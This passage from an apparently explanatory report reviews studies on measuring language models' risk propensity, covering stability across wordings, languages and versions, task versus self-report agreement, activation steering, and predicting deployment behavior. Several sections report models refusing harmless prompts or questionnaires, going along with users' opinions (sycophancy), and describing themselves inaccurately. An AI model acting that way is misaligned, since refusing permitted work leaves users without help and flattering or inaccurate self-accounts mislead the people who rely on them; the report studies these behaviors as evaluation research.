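| Task | Stakes × 10 | Stakes × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock fund or bonds | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Investment | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Six gambles | 0.64 | 0.45 |

The square roots of these figures are the correlations between rankings, which range from 0.67 to 0.97. This is good evidence that the differences between the 50 models weren't mostly due to chance. But the prompts were otherwise the same, so these correlations, like the 0.98 in the invented example, include each model's reaction to one wording as part of its preference.

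A model could also produce this kind of stability by habitually picking one end of a list. The prompt for the six gambles lists them from the safest, A, to the riskiest, F, and Ouyang and colleagues mention shuffling the answers only for the direct question. The investment task has a different problem. Each dollar has a 33% chance of winning $2.50 and a 67% chance of being lost, for an average gain of about 16 cents. A risk-neutral model would therefore invest all $10, which Ouyang and colleagues place at the "Daredevil" end of their scale.

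They also found that alignment tuning makes models more cautious. They trained five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, then repeated the tasks. Across tasks, a 10% increase in a model's ethics score went with a 2% to 8% decrease in its appetite for risk. Mistral-7B changed the most. Its average investment fell from $5.65 to $1.05, and its rating of its own willingness to take risks fell from 6.28 to 4.05.

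It is less clear that the training changed Mistral's attitude to risk. When Ouyang and colleagues told the original model to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, it invested $8.16, $7.16 and $1.78. The fully tuned model invested nothing under any of the three instructions. They interpret this as a lasting aversion to risk, but the model may simply have become less responsive to the prompt. Testing it with an asset that can't lose money would help distinguish the two explanations.

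### New wordings and new scenarios

Mikaelson and colleagues measured the effects of random variation and wording separately in their task, a choice between a sure amount and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They asked about each sure amount 50 times. They also wrote 37 rephrasings of the prompt and 31 versions that added a sentence which shouldn't affect the choice, such as a remark that a financial advisor would review the answer. The table shows the shift, in tokens, in the sure amount that a model treated as equal to the gamble.

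| Model | Repeated calls (standard deviation) | Rephrased prompts | Added sentences | Sure amounts shown together or separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns give the largest difference between versions, but for the rephrased prompts and added sentences, Mikaelson and colleagues left out the 20% of versions that varied most. Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models because its results have the largest spread, although they describe it as the most stable.

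Three of the four models were thus almost unaffected by wording on this gamble, which fits their tendency to follow the expected payoff. In scenarios where models avoided risk, rewording shifted their choices by 0.15 to 0.24 on a normalized scale when a low outcome meant less of something, such as revenue, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 when it triggered a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models answer consistently when a scenario points to one clear rule, whether to maximize the payoff or to prevent the disaster.

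A model with a stable risk attitude on one gamble may show a different attitude on another. Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected payoff from $10 to $10 million and measured the share of it each model would give up to avoid the risk. That share rose from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from about 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. The order of these models barely changed, which fits the stable rankings that Ouyang and colleagues found, but a threshold set with small stakes would be wrong for large ones.

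Older and smaller models are more sensitive to wording. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), which used 35 pairs of lotteries, concludes that a problem's wording can systematically shape a model's choices. It recommends checking that a fitted utility function's parameters are stable before reading them as risk preferences. In experiments by Ge and colleagues, changing the order of the two gambles or describing gains as losses strongly affected conversational models but hardly affected reasoning models. Increasing the number of calls from 10 to 50 made little difference, so chance wasn't the main problem.

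The result can also depend on how a study defines consistency. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models tests of sexism, racism and moral values. By one measure, the consistency of most models' answers across five random seeds was within the normal human range. But a second measure, the proportion of consistent responses, was much lower for most models. It was only 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B on the racism test.

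Some changes of wording can legitimately change a model's score. Wang, Li and Chen gave six models a 13-question risk questionnaire with neutral, cautious and aggressive instructions. Under neutral instructions, the scores were stable over 20 random generations. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with neutral instructions, 15.9 when told to be cautious and 44.6 when told to be aggressive. These differences show that the model follows instructions, so evaluators shouldn't count them as unreliability. The study averaged scores over five phrasings of each instruction, which reduces the effect of phrasing but doesn't show how large it is.

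### Another language

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, compared GPT-4o and o1-mini with survey respondents in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. They gave each model a respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked it to answer a series of lottery questions as that person. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, they ran the prompts in both English and Chinese. The table shows the average coefficient of relative risk aversion, r, which is higher for more cautious choices.

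| | Real respondents | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The Nanjing survey used the standard Holt-Laury payoffs, under which an r of 0.36 corresponds to five safe choices out of ten and an r of 0.95 to seven. Switching to Chinese therefore made GPT-4o's simulated respondents much more cautious. The other three differences were small, and one went in the opposite direction. In all four comparisons, the simulated respondents were further from the real ones when the prompts were in Chinese, even though most of the original data came from surveys in Chinese.

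The models in this study were imitating people, so the results don't show that the models' own risk propensity changes with language. Song and colleagues also used only one translation, so its phrasing could have caused the difference. Several independent translations would help separate the effect of the language from that of the wording.

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires in English and Chinese, five times in each language. None of the questionnaires measured risk propensity. Repeated runs in the same language agreed well. A classifier trained on the other runs identified which model had produced a set of answers 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. When it was trained on one language and tested on the other, its accuracy was at most 78%.

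Models keep recognizable patterns of answers across languages, but a response bias can produce such patterns. The language also affected whether models answered. Kimi-K2 gave no valid answer to 34% of the English items after up to five attempts, compared with 6% of the Chinese ones. Comparing only the valid answers would therefore mean comparing partly different sets of questions.

### A later version behind the same name

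Developers often update a model without changing the name that customers use. Ouyang and colleagues warn that such an update could make a strategy built around the model's risk preferences unsuitable, although they didn't test one. Their concern seems reasonable, since tuning Mistral on only 178 examples greatly changed its scores in their experiment.

There is little direct evidence about silent updates. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes a two-week test of two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo that found no significant change in average Big Five scores, but this result covers only one old model and a personality questionnaire. Shao and colleagues used a second version of their instructions about ten weeks after the first, so they can't tell whether changes in the answers came from the new wording or from model updates.

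Results can differ greatly between versions with different names. In tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, GPT-4 mini treated 7.2 tokens for certain as equal to a gamble with an expected payoff of 10, which is clearly risk-averse, whereas GPT-4.1 mini treated 10.0 as equal. Claude Opus 5 answered all 17,750 calls in the main tests, but Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many of the same prompts that the researchers left it out of the analysis. On one task about the model's own autonomy, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did.

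Evaluators should record which version of a model they tested, and can often request an exact, dated one. After an update, they should rerun the old prompts on the new version. In the invented example with ten wordings and ten calls each, the difference between two scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.0004) ≈ 0.03 from chance alone. If the effects of wording on the new version are also independent of those on the old one, the standard error for generalizing to new wordings is √(2 × 0.0019) ≈ 0.06. A change of 0.08 would then be good evidence that the model answers these ten prompts differently, but weak evidence of a general change in its risk propensity.

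### Are models from one family separate respondents?

Researchers usually count each model as one respondent when they calculate reliability coefficients and correlations across models. But a developer may release a family of models in several sizes, with similar training data and methods. If those similarities make their scores alike, ten models from one family provide less information than ten unrelated models, just as ten siblings would provide less than ten unrelated people in a human study.

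A standard formula from survey research shows how much this could matter. If N models come from families of m models each, and the scores of two models in the same family correlate at ρ, the effective number of respondents for estimating an average is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For a hypothetical set of 20 models in four families of five, with a ρ of 0.6, the effective sample size is 20/3.4, or about six. The formula is only a rough guide for reliability coefficients, and the right value of ρ depends on the test.

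Models from the same family do not always behave similarly. Shao and colleagues found nearly overlapping profiles for two Claude models but clearly different ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash and its smaller variant, Flash-Lite. Ouyang and colleagues also report that risk preferences can differ greatly within a family. In Hung's study, two models built on the same Llama base had almost unrelated preferences (a correlation of 0.05). However, one of them gave valid answers to only 37% of the questions, so its profile may have been mostly noise.

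Models from different developers can also make very similar choices. In experiments by Ge and colleagues, the choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at more than 0.8 with each other, but typically at 0.6 or lower with those of conversational models, including models from the same developers. Training for mathematical reasoning seems to matter more here than the developer. A sample of 20 models from 20 companies could therefore consist of two groups of similar models.

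The safest approach is to treat size variants as related unless the data show otherwise. Ouyang and colleagues did this in their regressions by allowing the errors of models with the same base to be correlated. An evaluator can also resample whole families when calculating a confidence interval, or repeat the analysis with one model from each family. If the coefficient drops sharply when one large family is removed, it mostly reflects the difference between that family and the rest, and is weak evidence of how well the test distinguishes the other models.

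## Checking whether tasks and self-reports agree

A model can score consistently on both a card task and a questionnaire, yet appear risk-seeking on one and cautious on the other. In people, behavioral tasks and self-reports correlate weakly even after a correction for noise. Researchers have tested for agreement in language models using several designs, each suited to a different question, so the results of one can't stand in for those of another.

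### Three designs

In a correlation across models, each model contributes one self-report score and one task score. A positive correlation means that models that describe themselves as bolder also tend to take more risks on the task. A team choosing between models needs this kind of evidence, but producing it requires many models. With 25 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.69.

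In a correlation across settings, the evaluator runs one model many times with different temperatures or system prompts. A positive result means that when the model describes itself as bolder, it also plays more boldly. This doesn't help to rank models, as an invented example shows:

| Model | Self-rating in three settings | Cards turned in those settings | Average self-rating | Average cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
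| P | 2, 3, 4 | 19, 20, 21 | 3 | 20 |
| Q | 4, 5, 6 | 13, 14, 15 | 5 | 14 |
| R | 6, 7, 8 | 7, 8, 9 | 7 | 8 |

Within each model, the correlation between self-reported boldness and the number of cards turned is 1. Across the three models' averages it is −1, because the model with the boldest self-description turns the fewest cards.

In an intervention, the evaluator changes something about the model, such as its instructions, and checks whether the task and self-report scores both change. Only this design of the three shows cause and effect. But if one score doesn't change, the intervention may have been too weak or aimed at the wrong thing, and if both change, the model may just be following the same instruction twice.

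### Persona prompts

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found that persona prompts changed how models described themselves but not how they played the card task. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and on self-regulation (control over impulses and progress toward goals). The models also did tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (a tendency to go along with the user's opinion).

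Without special personas, about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only the largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance.

Next, the team gave the models a highly self-regulated persona, because self-regulated people tend to take fewer risks. They tested how well a model's scores predicted whether it had the persona. With the other traits held constant, a self-regulation score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of the persona by roughly 9 to 18, depending on prompt style. A one-standard-deviation increase in risk-taking on the card task multiplied the odds by between 0.87 and 1.22, and none of these effects was significant.

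Han and colleagues found that a general description of a character, which described self-control but didn't mention risk, changed the models' answers about themselves, but the change didn't carry over to a card game. This finding doesn't apply to every prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found with Mistral-7B that a prompt that names risk can change what a model does.

### Asking about specific intentions

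Broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so the models might have looked inconsistent only because the questionnaires were too general. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) tested this with 11 models and four tasks. It compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that the best predictor of an act is the intention to perform that particular act. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

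For the card task, the team asked the model whether it intended to follow a loss-averse or a gain-seeking strategy, then scored how closely its play matched the strategy. Three temperatures, three random seeds, three system prompts and two strategies gave 54 observations per model. The correlations below were calculated across these settings within each model, then averaged over the 11 models. The stability columns show the correlation between scores from a shared conversation and scores from separate ones.

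| Task | Agreement in one conversation | Agreement in separate conversations | Stability of behavior | Stability of self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card task | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.59 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The honesty row uses the model's attitude toward a strategy instead of its intention. The negative figures for implicit bias mean that models made more stereotyped associations in settings where they expressed a stronger intention to avoid them.

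Answers to specific questions matched behavior better than broad trait scores did. On the card, sycophancy and honesty tasks, no Big Five trait correlated with behavior at more than 0.07. Of 88 correlations between traits and tasks, three were significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance.

For risk-taking, the improvement was small. Agreement between the card task and self-reports was 0.22 within one conversation (95% interval 0.14 to 0.30) and 0.12 in separate conversations. Both values are weak, and the difference between them wasn't significant, so the results don't establish that agreement depends on sharing a conversation.

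Noise could explain much of this weakness. Kocielnik and colleagues describe the self-reports as highly consistent between sessions on all four tasks, but 0.23 for the card task is low. If the two stability figures are treated as reliabilities, the card-task scores could correlate at no more than √(0.41 × 0.23) ≈ 0.31, and correcting 0.12 for noise gives about 0.39. This estimate is rough because the stability figures also include any effect of moving the questionnaire to another conversation. The intention questions for the card game had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.52 when the models had personas, so a better set of questions might show more agreement.

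When the team replaced the 27 combinations of temperature, seed and system prompt with 30 personas, self-reports became more stable in 75% of the model-task pairs. But in models where tasks and self-reports had not agreed across separate conversations, they still did not agree.

### How priming produces agreement

A language model reads the conversation so far each time it produces a token. If that conversation includes its own statement that it intends to avoid losses, it may turn few cards in the card game that follows simply to continue the pattern. The question can have the same effect, because asking about a loss-averse strategy suggests one. This effect, called priming, can make statements and behavior agree within a conversation even if the model has no lasting attitude to risk.

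Sycophancy is the clearest case. The models almost never gave in to the user's opinion when they had answered questions about independent judgment earlier in the same conversation. When the questionnaire was in a separate conversation, several of them gave in most of the time. Self-reports were fairly stable between the two conditions, at 0.59, while the figure for behavior was about zero. The agreement of 0.47 between self-reports and behavior had therefore depended on the questionnaire being in the same conversation.

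Most of the agreement on honesty remained when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, so priming doesn't explain all of the agreement between self-reports and tasks. An evaluator who wants to know whether a self-report predicts how a model will behave in later use should therefore separate the two in this way. Reversing their order within one conversation isn't enough, since the model could then describe itself to match how it just played the game.

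Running the task and the self-report in separate conversations doesn't remove every influence they share. A system prompt that tells the model to be careful can affect both scores, and a tendency to pick high numbers can also make them correlate.

### Steering a model from the inside

Prompting alone doesn't show whether a questionnaire and a task give different results because they put the model in different states. In a later study, Kocielnik and colleagues used activation steering to make the same change inside the model during both the questionnaire and the task. Activation steering alters the numbers a model computes as it reads, without altering the text.

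Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To build a steering direction, a researcher records the activations in two contrasting conditions, such as an instruction to take risks and an instruction to avoid them. Subtracting one average from the other gives a list of differences, which is the direction. The researcher then adds it to the activations while the model does something else:

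new activations = old activations + α × σ × v

Here v is the direction scaled to length 1, σ is how much the model's activations normally vary along it, and α is the dose. The team ran each test once with α = 1 and once with α = −1 and took the difference as the effect.

They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the balloon task, the card task, a Big Five questionnaire and DOSPERT. As a control, they steered the models in random directions. The table gives the median effect, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random steering. Effects above about 3.5 counted as clear.

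| Source of the direction | Effect on tasks | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task, such as "flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles typical of risk-takers | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions from descriptions of people had a clear effect in 31 of 40 tests with self-report questionnaires and in none of the 40 with tasks. Raising the dose to eight times the usual level didn't make them work on the tasks. This is stronger evidence than the persona result of Han and colleagues, because several of the descriptions were explicitly about risk.

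Task instructions seemed to affect both behavior and self-reports, but their effect on behavior came mostly from surface cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. Activation directions derived from the model's own choices strongly affected behavior but hardly affected self-reports. One such direction came from ranking 32 card-task rounds by how many cards the model tended to turn, then subtracting its average activations in the lower half from those in the upper half, without using any text about risk.

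The directions that changed behavior also had little in common with those that changed self-reports. After the team removed everything the behavior directions shared with the self-report directions, the behavior directions kept 92% to 97% of their effect on the tasks.

### Why the 7% matters

If one general attitude to risk guided a model in both tasks, steering it to turn more cards should also make it pump more. But steering directions derived from a model's own choices in one task kept only 7% of their effect on the other (95% interval 3% to 13%).

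For one method, the effects were as follows, in log-odds of choosing more than half of the available cards or pumps:

| Direction built from | Effect on card task | Effect on balloon task |
|---|---|---|
| Card task | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Balloon task | 0.03 | 1.63 |

If a model starts at even odds, an increase of 0.85 in log-odds raises the chance of turning more than half the cards from 50% to 70%. The same direction raises the chance of pumping more than halfway only from 50% to 53%.

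This is one possible reason two risk tasks might disagree even without noise. A model's choices in each game could depend on internal features specific to that game. More trials would then make each score more precise without bringing the scores closer together.

The result doesn't rule out a general attitude toward risk. A model probably turns more cards in rounds with better odds, so the direction may encode how good the round is instead of a willingness to take risks. This could mask a weaker general component. The models were also small, and they gave a single answer for each round or balloon instead of playing step by step.

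Another weakness of the balloon task is that the models rarely answered it with a bare number, so the scores came from about 4% of the probability they assigned to possible replies. The scores could at least respond to steering, since directions built from the balloon task had a large effect on them.

### Agreement across models

Steering shows what changes scores within a model, but not whether models that describe themselves as cautious behave more cautiously than other models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) is the largest study of that question in this report. Contreras wrote 300 questions about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and not about gambling. The aim was to test whether earlier studies had failed because they used traits designed for people.

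The 25 models answered every question 30 times. Their answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Each had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. The models also answered 20 ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies on the same five qualities.

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.18. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, although its interval included zero. Guardedness, the quality closest to caution, had a correlation of −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Noise in the ratings can't explain the −0.14 correlation, because the ratings were repeatable enough to allow a correlation of nearly 0.8.

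Contreras also found that self-reports disagreed with each other. The models' rankings on direct questions were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −0.07. Ratings by other language models were a poor substitute for human ratings. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by three AI judges but at only 0.18 with ratings by people.

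These results count against using self-reports to choose between models. Kocielnik and colleagues, however, suggest that differences between models' self-reports follow differences in their behavior. The two studies measured different behaviors, and 25 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation for any one behavior. But a team shouldn't assume that a useful correlation exists for risk.

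### DOSPERT scores for models

DOSPERT asks about risk directly, so it might seem a better match for a risk task. In *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues gave 12 models a 50-item version with a five-point scale. They expressed each score as a percentage of the maximum, so the lowest possible score is 20.

| Domain | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
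| Social | 52 | 74 |
| Recreational | 52 | 82 |
| Financial | 36 | 80 |
| Health and safety | 20 | 52 |
| Ethical | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 38.4 | 61.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest total and Llama 3.2 (3B) the highest. When six of the models took the test five times, the standard deviation of a model's total was between 0.4 and 2.2 points, so the differences between the extremes weren't due to chance. (The paper also prints a mean of 70.19 for Claude, which must be an error, since its highest score was 40.)

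Zeng and colleagues conclude that models have relatively stable risk attitudes, but their study didn't include a behavioral task. DOSPERT also has no reverse-keyed items, so a model that tends to choose low numbers will look cautious in every domain.

The ethical scores also have little variation to correlate with other measures, because five of the 12 models gave the lowest possible answer to all ten items. The team wrote a longer questionnaire, the Ethical Decision-Making Risk Attitude Scale (EDRAS), with 106 statements about acts such as falsifying time records or ignoring a traffic sign. It uses a seven-point scale, so the lowest possible score is 14.3% of the maximum. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16.2% and Vicuna (7B) scored 43.1%, a much wider range.

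Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to answer EDRAS. An evaluator should report refusals separately, because excluding the model would remove the one that looked most cautious on DOSPERT, and giving it the lowest score would treat a refusal as a measurement.

Eight models have scores on both questionnaires. Their EDRAS rankings have a correlation of 0.59 with their rankings on the ethical part of DOSPERT and 0.20 with their rankings on the DOSPERT total. This fits the view that even self-reported risk-taking depends on the domain, although eight models are too few to be sure.

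### Tasks that rank models in the same order

The best evidence for a general disposition comes from comparing tasks with each other. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* tested six models on flying a drone through uncertain wind, deciding how urgently a patient needed care, and investing in assets of different volatility. In each task, the model also rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers scored how boldly it acted at a given level of danger.

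The medical and investment tasks ranked all six models in the same order. Two unrelated rankings of six models would match by chance once in 720 times. The drone task agreed less well, with a rank correlation of 0.33 with each of the others. Grok 4 took the most risk in the drone task and the least in the other two, and excluding it made all three rankings identical. The researchers excluded it after seeing the results, but the agreement between the medical and investment tasks doesn't depend on that exclusion.

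The ranking may partly reflect how models use the danger scale. Suppose two models make the same decisions, but one rates every situation 20 points higher. When they are compared at a rating of 60, that model is in a situation the other would rate 40, so it looks bolder. The same difference in ratings across all three tasks would produce the same ranking each time. An evaluator could check this by comparing the models' decisions in identical situations, without using their danger ratings.

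Even if the agreement is real, it doesn't contradict the steering results. A developer's training could make a model cautious in medicine and in finance through separate internal features. The model would then rank as cautious on both tasks, but a steering direction that changed one decision might not change the other.

### Two dispositions, none, or poor instruments

There are at least three ways to explain the weak agreement. A model may have one disposition that guides its actions and another that guides its self-descriptions. It may have no general disposition, only separate responses to each task. Or the instruments may be too noisy or biased to reveal a disposition that exists. They predict different patterns once the evaluator has used separate conversations, balanced the answer options and corrected for noise:

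| Explanation | Task with task | Self-report with self-report | Task with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dispositions for acting and describing | High | High | Low |
| No general disposition | Low | Low, or high only through shared wording or habits | Low |
| One disposition, poor instruments | Rises as the tests improve | Rises as the tests improve | Rises as the tests improve |

The steering results only partly support the idea of two separate dispositions. Descriptions of risk-takers and Big Five profiles both shifted scores on two different questionnaires, so self-descriptions seem to have something in common. But directions from the card task didn't carry over to the balloon task. If there were a disposition to act riskily separate from self-description, a direction that increased risk-taking in one game should increase it in others, even if it had no effect on questionnaires.

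The simplest explanation for the results in that study is that its four small models have no general disposition toward risk. The main reason not to extend this explanation to all models is that models ranked in the same order in medicine and investment. A stronger test would use both designs on the same models, checking whether the models keep their order across tasks and whether steering from one task transfers to the others.

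Poor measures clearly contribute to low correlations between tasks and self-reports. Models' self-reports of specific intentions predicted their play in the card task better than self-reports of broad traits did, and both the intentions and the play were unstable between conversations. An evaluator therefore can't interpret a low correlation without estimating the reliability of both the task and the self-report for the same set of models.

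Better reliability alone may not produce agreement. Contreras's questionnaire was highly reliable, and about half of its direct questions were reverse-keyed, yet it barely predicted how people rated the models.

### Why self-report should not be the standard

When a questionnaire and a task disagree, the questionnaire isn't necessarily the more reliable measure of a language model's risk propensity. The evidence on people gives some support for trusting the questionnaire, but it depends on experience and acquaintances that a model doesn't have. A model's self-reports also change with the format of the question. Direct questions and scenarios can rank the same models in unrelated orders, so an evaluator who made self-report the standard would have to choose between them.

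Asking a model about its state can also change the state the evaluator wants to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9 during conversations. They compared the ratings with scores from probes, which are internal directions that distinguish, for example, impulsive text from text about planning. The ratings were only weakly related to the probe scores before the question, but more strongly to the scores just after it.

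Asking the question shifted the probe scores by a median of about three standard deviations. A question about the length of the model's last reply shifted them just as much, so the shift isn't specific to questions about feelings. A rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and concept. The four concepts include impulsivity, which is related to risk propensity, but not risk propensity itself. The results still count against treating a model's numerical self-rating as a direct reading of a state that existed before the question.

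The strongest evidence in favor of self-reports is a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, cited by Kocielnik and colleagues, in which models trained on risky choices went on to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Training can therefore change behavior and self-description together. But when Kocielnik and colleagues steered models with one direction that increased risk-taking and another that lowered self-reported risk, or the reverse, the two scores moved opposite ways in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

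Comparing a task with a questionnaire isn't enough to tell whether the task works. The two may agree only because of priming or a shared answering habit, and disagreement alone doesn't show that the task has failed. Self-reports are worth measuring in their own right when users will ask a model how cautious it is. An evaluator can report them beside the task score and say whether the two match.

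## Testing whether a score predicts behavior outside the test

A risk score can be free of response bias, stable across wordings and consistent with a second task, yet be unrelated to what a model does when it manages money or servers. The only way to find out is to predict that behavior from the score and check the prediction. This is the most useful check an evaluator can run, partly because it doesn't require settling whether the model has a general disposition toward risk. If the number of cards a model turns over predicts how much money it will later put into a single stock, a bank can use the card task without knowing why the two are linked.

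### Setting up the prediction

The evaluator should start by defining the deployment behavior so that someone could count it in a log. For example, "puts more than 20% of the portfolio into one stock" is specific enough to count, while "reckless trading" is too vague. The evaluator should also check how reliable the measure of this behavior is, because noise in the log weakens the correlation between task scores and behavior as much as noise in the task does.

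The evaluator must also design the test without using the behavior it is meant to predict. An evaluator who tries 20 tasks and keeps the one that best matches the trading logs will get a good match partly by luck. It is safer to write down the tasks, the scoring rule and the predicted result before opening the logs. The test and the behavior should also occur in separate conversations, so that neither can prime the other.

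*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of design to study preferences unrelated to risk. The researchers asked five leading models to choose between pairs drawn from 72 entities that a donor might support. In separate queries, the models' advice about where to donate matched these preferences almost exactly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The preferences were much worse predictors of performance. On a reading test where correct answers would earn money for an entity, two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear difference. The researchers found no effect on performance in complex agentic tasks.

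The advice question closely resembled the original question, which probably helps explain the high correlations. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that utility functions fitted to seven models' choices between outcomes predicted 94.4% of held-out choices of the same kind, but the preferences did not act as incentives for the models' behavior. Similarly, a price list that predicts a model's choices on a second price list is still weak evidence of how the model will behave as an agent.

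The prediction also has to beat one based on capability alone. A weak model may turn too many cards because it misjudges the odds, and lose money in trading for the same reason. If x is the risk score, y is the share of reckless trades and c is a capability score, the correlation between x and y with capability held constant is

(r_xy − r_xc × r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²))

Suppose that, across a group of models, capability correlates at −0.6 with the risk score and at −0.7 with reckless trades, while the risk score correlates at 0.42 with reckless trades. The partial correlation between the risk score and reckless trades, controlling for capability, is zero because its numerator is 0.42 − (−0.6)(−0.7) = 0. The risk score therefore adds nothing to a linear prediction of reckless trades from capability.

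A team with only one model can't compute a correlation across models, but it can use the model's score to predict individual decisions. Suppose the model's choices on a price list give an r of 0.5, which means it values money by its square root. A 50% chance of $100 is then worth the same to it as a sure $25. As a purchasing agent, it should choose a sure saving of $36 over a 50% chance of saving $100. This choice would be evidence for the score because a model that follows expected payoffs should gamble. If the sure saving were $60, both models should take it, so a correct prediction would be no evidence for the score.

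*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted models' preferences only to their answers to separate questions, then used those preferences to predict the final round of games involving money and the environment. Planning ahead no longer matters in that round. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff.

### An ideal band of risk aversion

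Romero-Alvarado and colleagues developed a way to predict success from a propensity. Since a model can be too reckless or too cautious for a question about risk, each question has an ideal band, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. A model's propensity θ runs from about −3 (extremely risk-seeking) to +3 (extremely risk-averse), and success means choosing the option that an unbiased chooser would pick. The probability of success is

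P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′h)²

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), h is half the width of the band, and a′ = a + e^(1/h) − 1 for a basic slope a.

The first factor falls toward zero as the model becomes too reckless, and the second does so as it becomes too cautious. Dividing by σ(a′h)² makes success certain in the middle of the band. The adjusted slope a′ is steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability of success at the limits close to one half (between 0.50 and 0.57 when a = 1). If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes a standard curve for capability tests, where the probability of success only rises.

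A single ideal point would not be enough, because the band is centered on 0 both for a question that every model can answer, whatever its attitude to risk, and for a question that only a perfectly neutral model can answer.

In the earlier choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, the band is [−3, 1]. With a = 1, the half-width h is 2, a′ is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, and σ(a′h)² is about 0.93. For GPT-4o, whose estimated propensity without any instruction about risk was −1.34, the formula gives

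σ(1.65 × 1.66) × σ(1.65 × 2.34) / 0.93 ≈ 0.94 × 0.98 / 0.93 ≈ 0.99

The table compares it with two other models and a hypothetical neutral one.

| Model | θ | First factor | Second factor | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.34 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | −2.79 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Neutral model | 0 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

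Llama 3.2 and the DeepSeek model would both often get this question wrong, but for opposite reasons, which a simple count of correct answers would not show. The formula is flawed, because in the last row it gives a neutral model a lower chance of success than the risk-seeking GPT-4o. A neutral model should always choose the $30 gamble, which has the highest expected payoff. The error occurs because the formula peaks at −1, the middle of the band, instead of at 0.

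Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated θ for 12 models by giving them 350 multiple-choice questions about risk. GPT-4.1 set the band for each question by judging, at each level of risk attitude, whether a chooser with that attitude would still pick the unbiased option. A model's estimated θ is the value that makes its pattern of successes and failures most likely.

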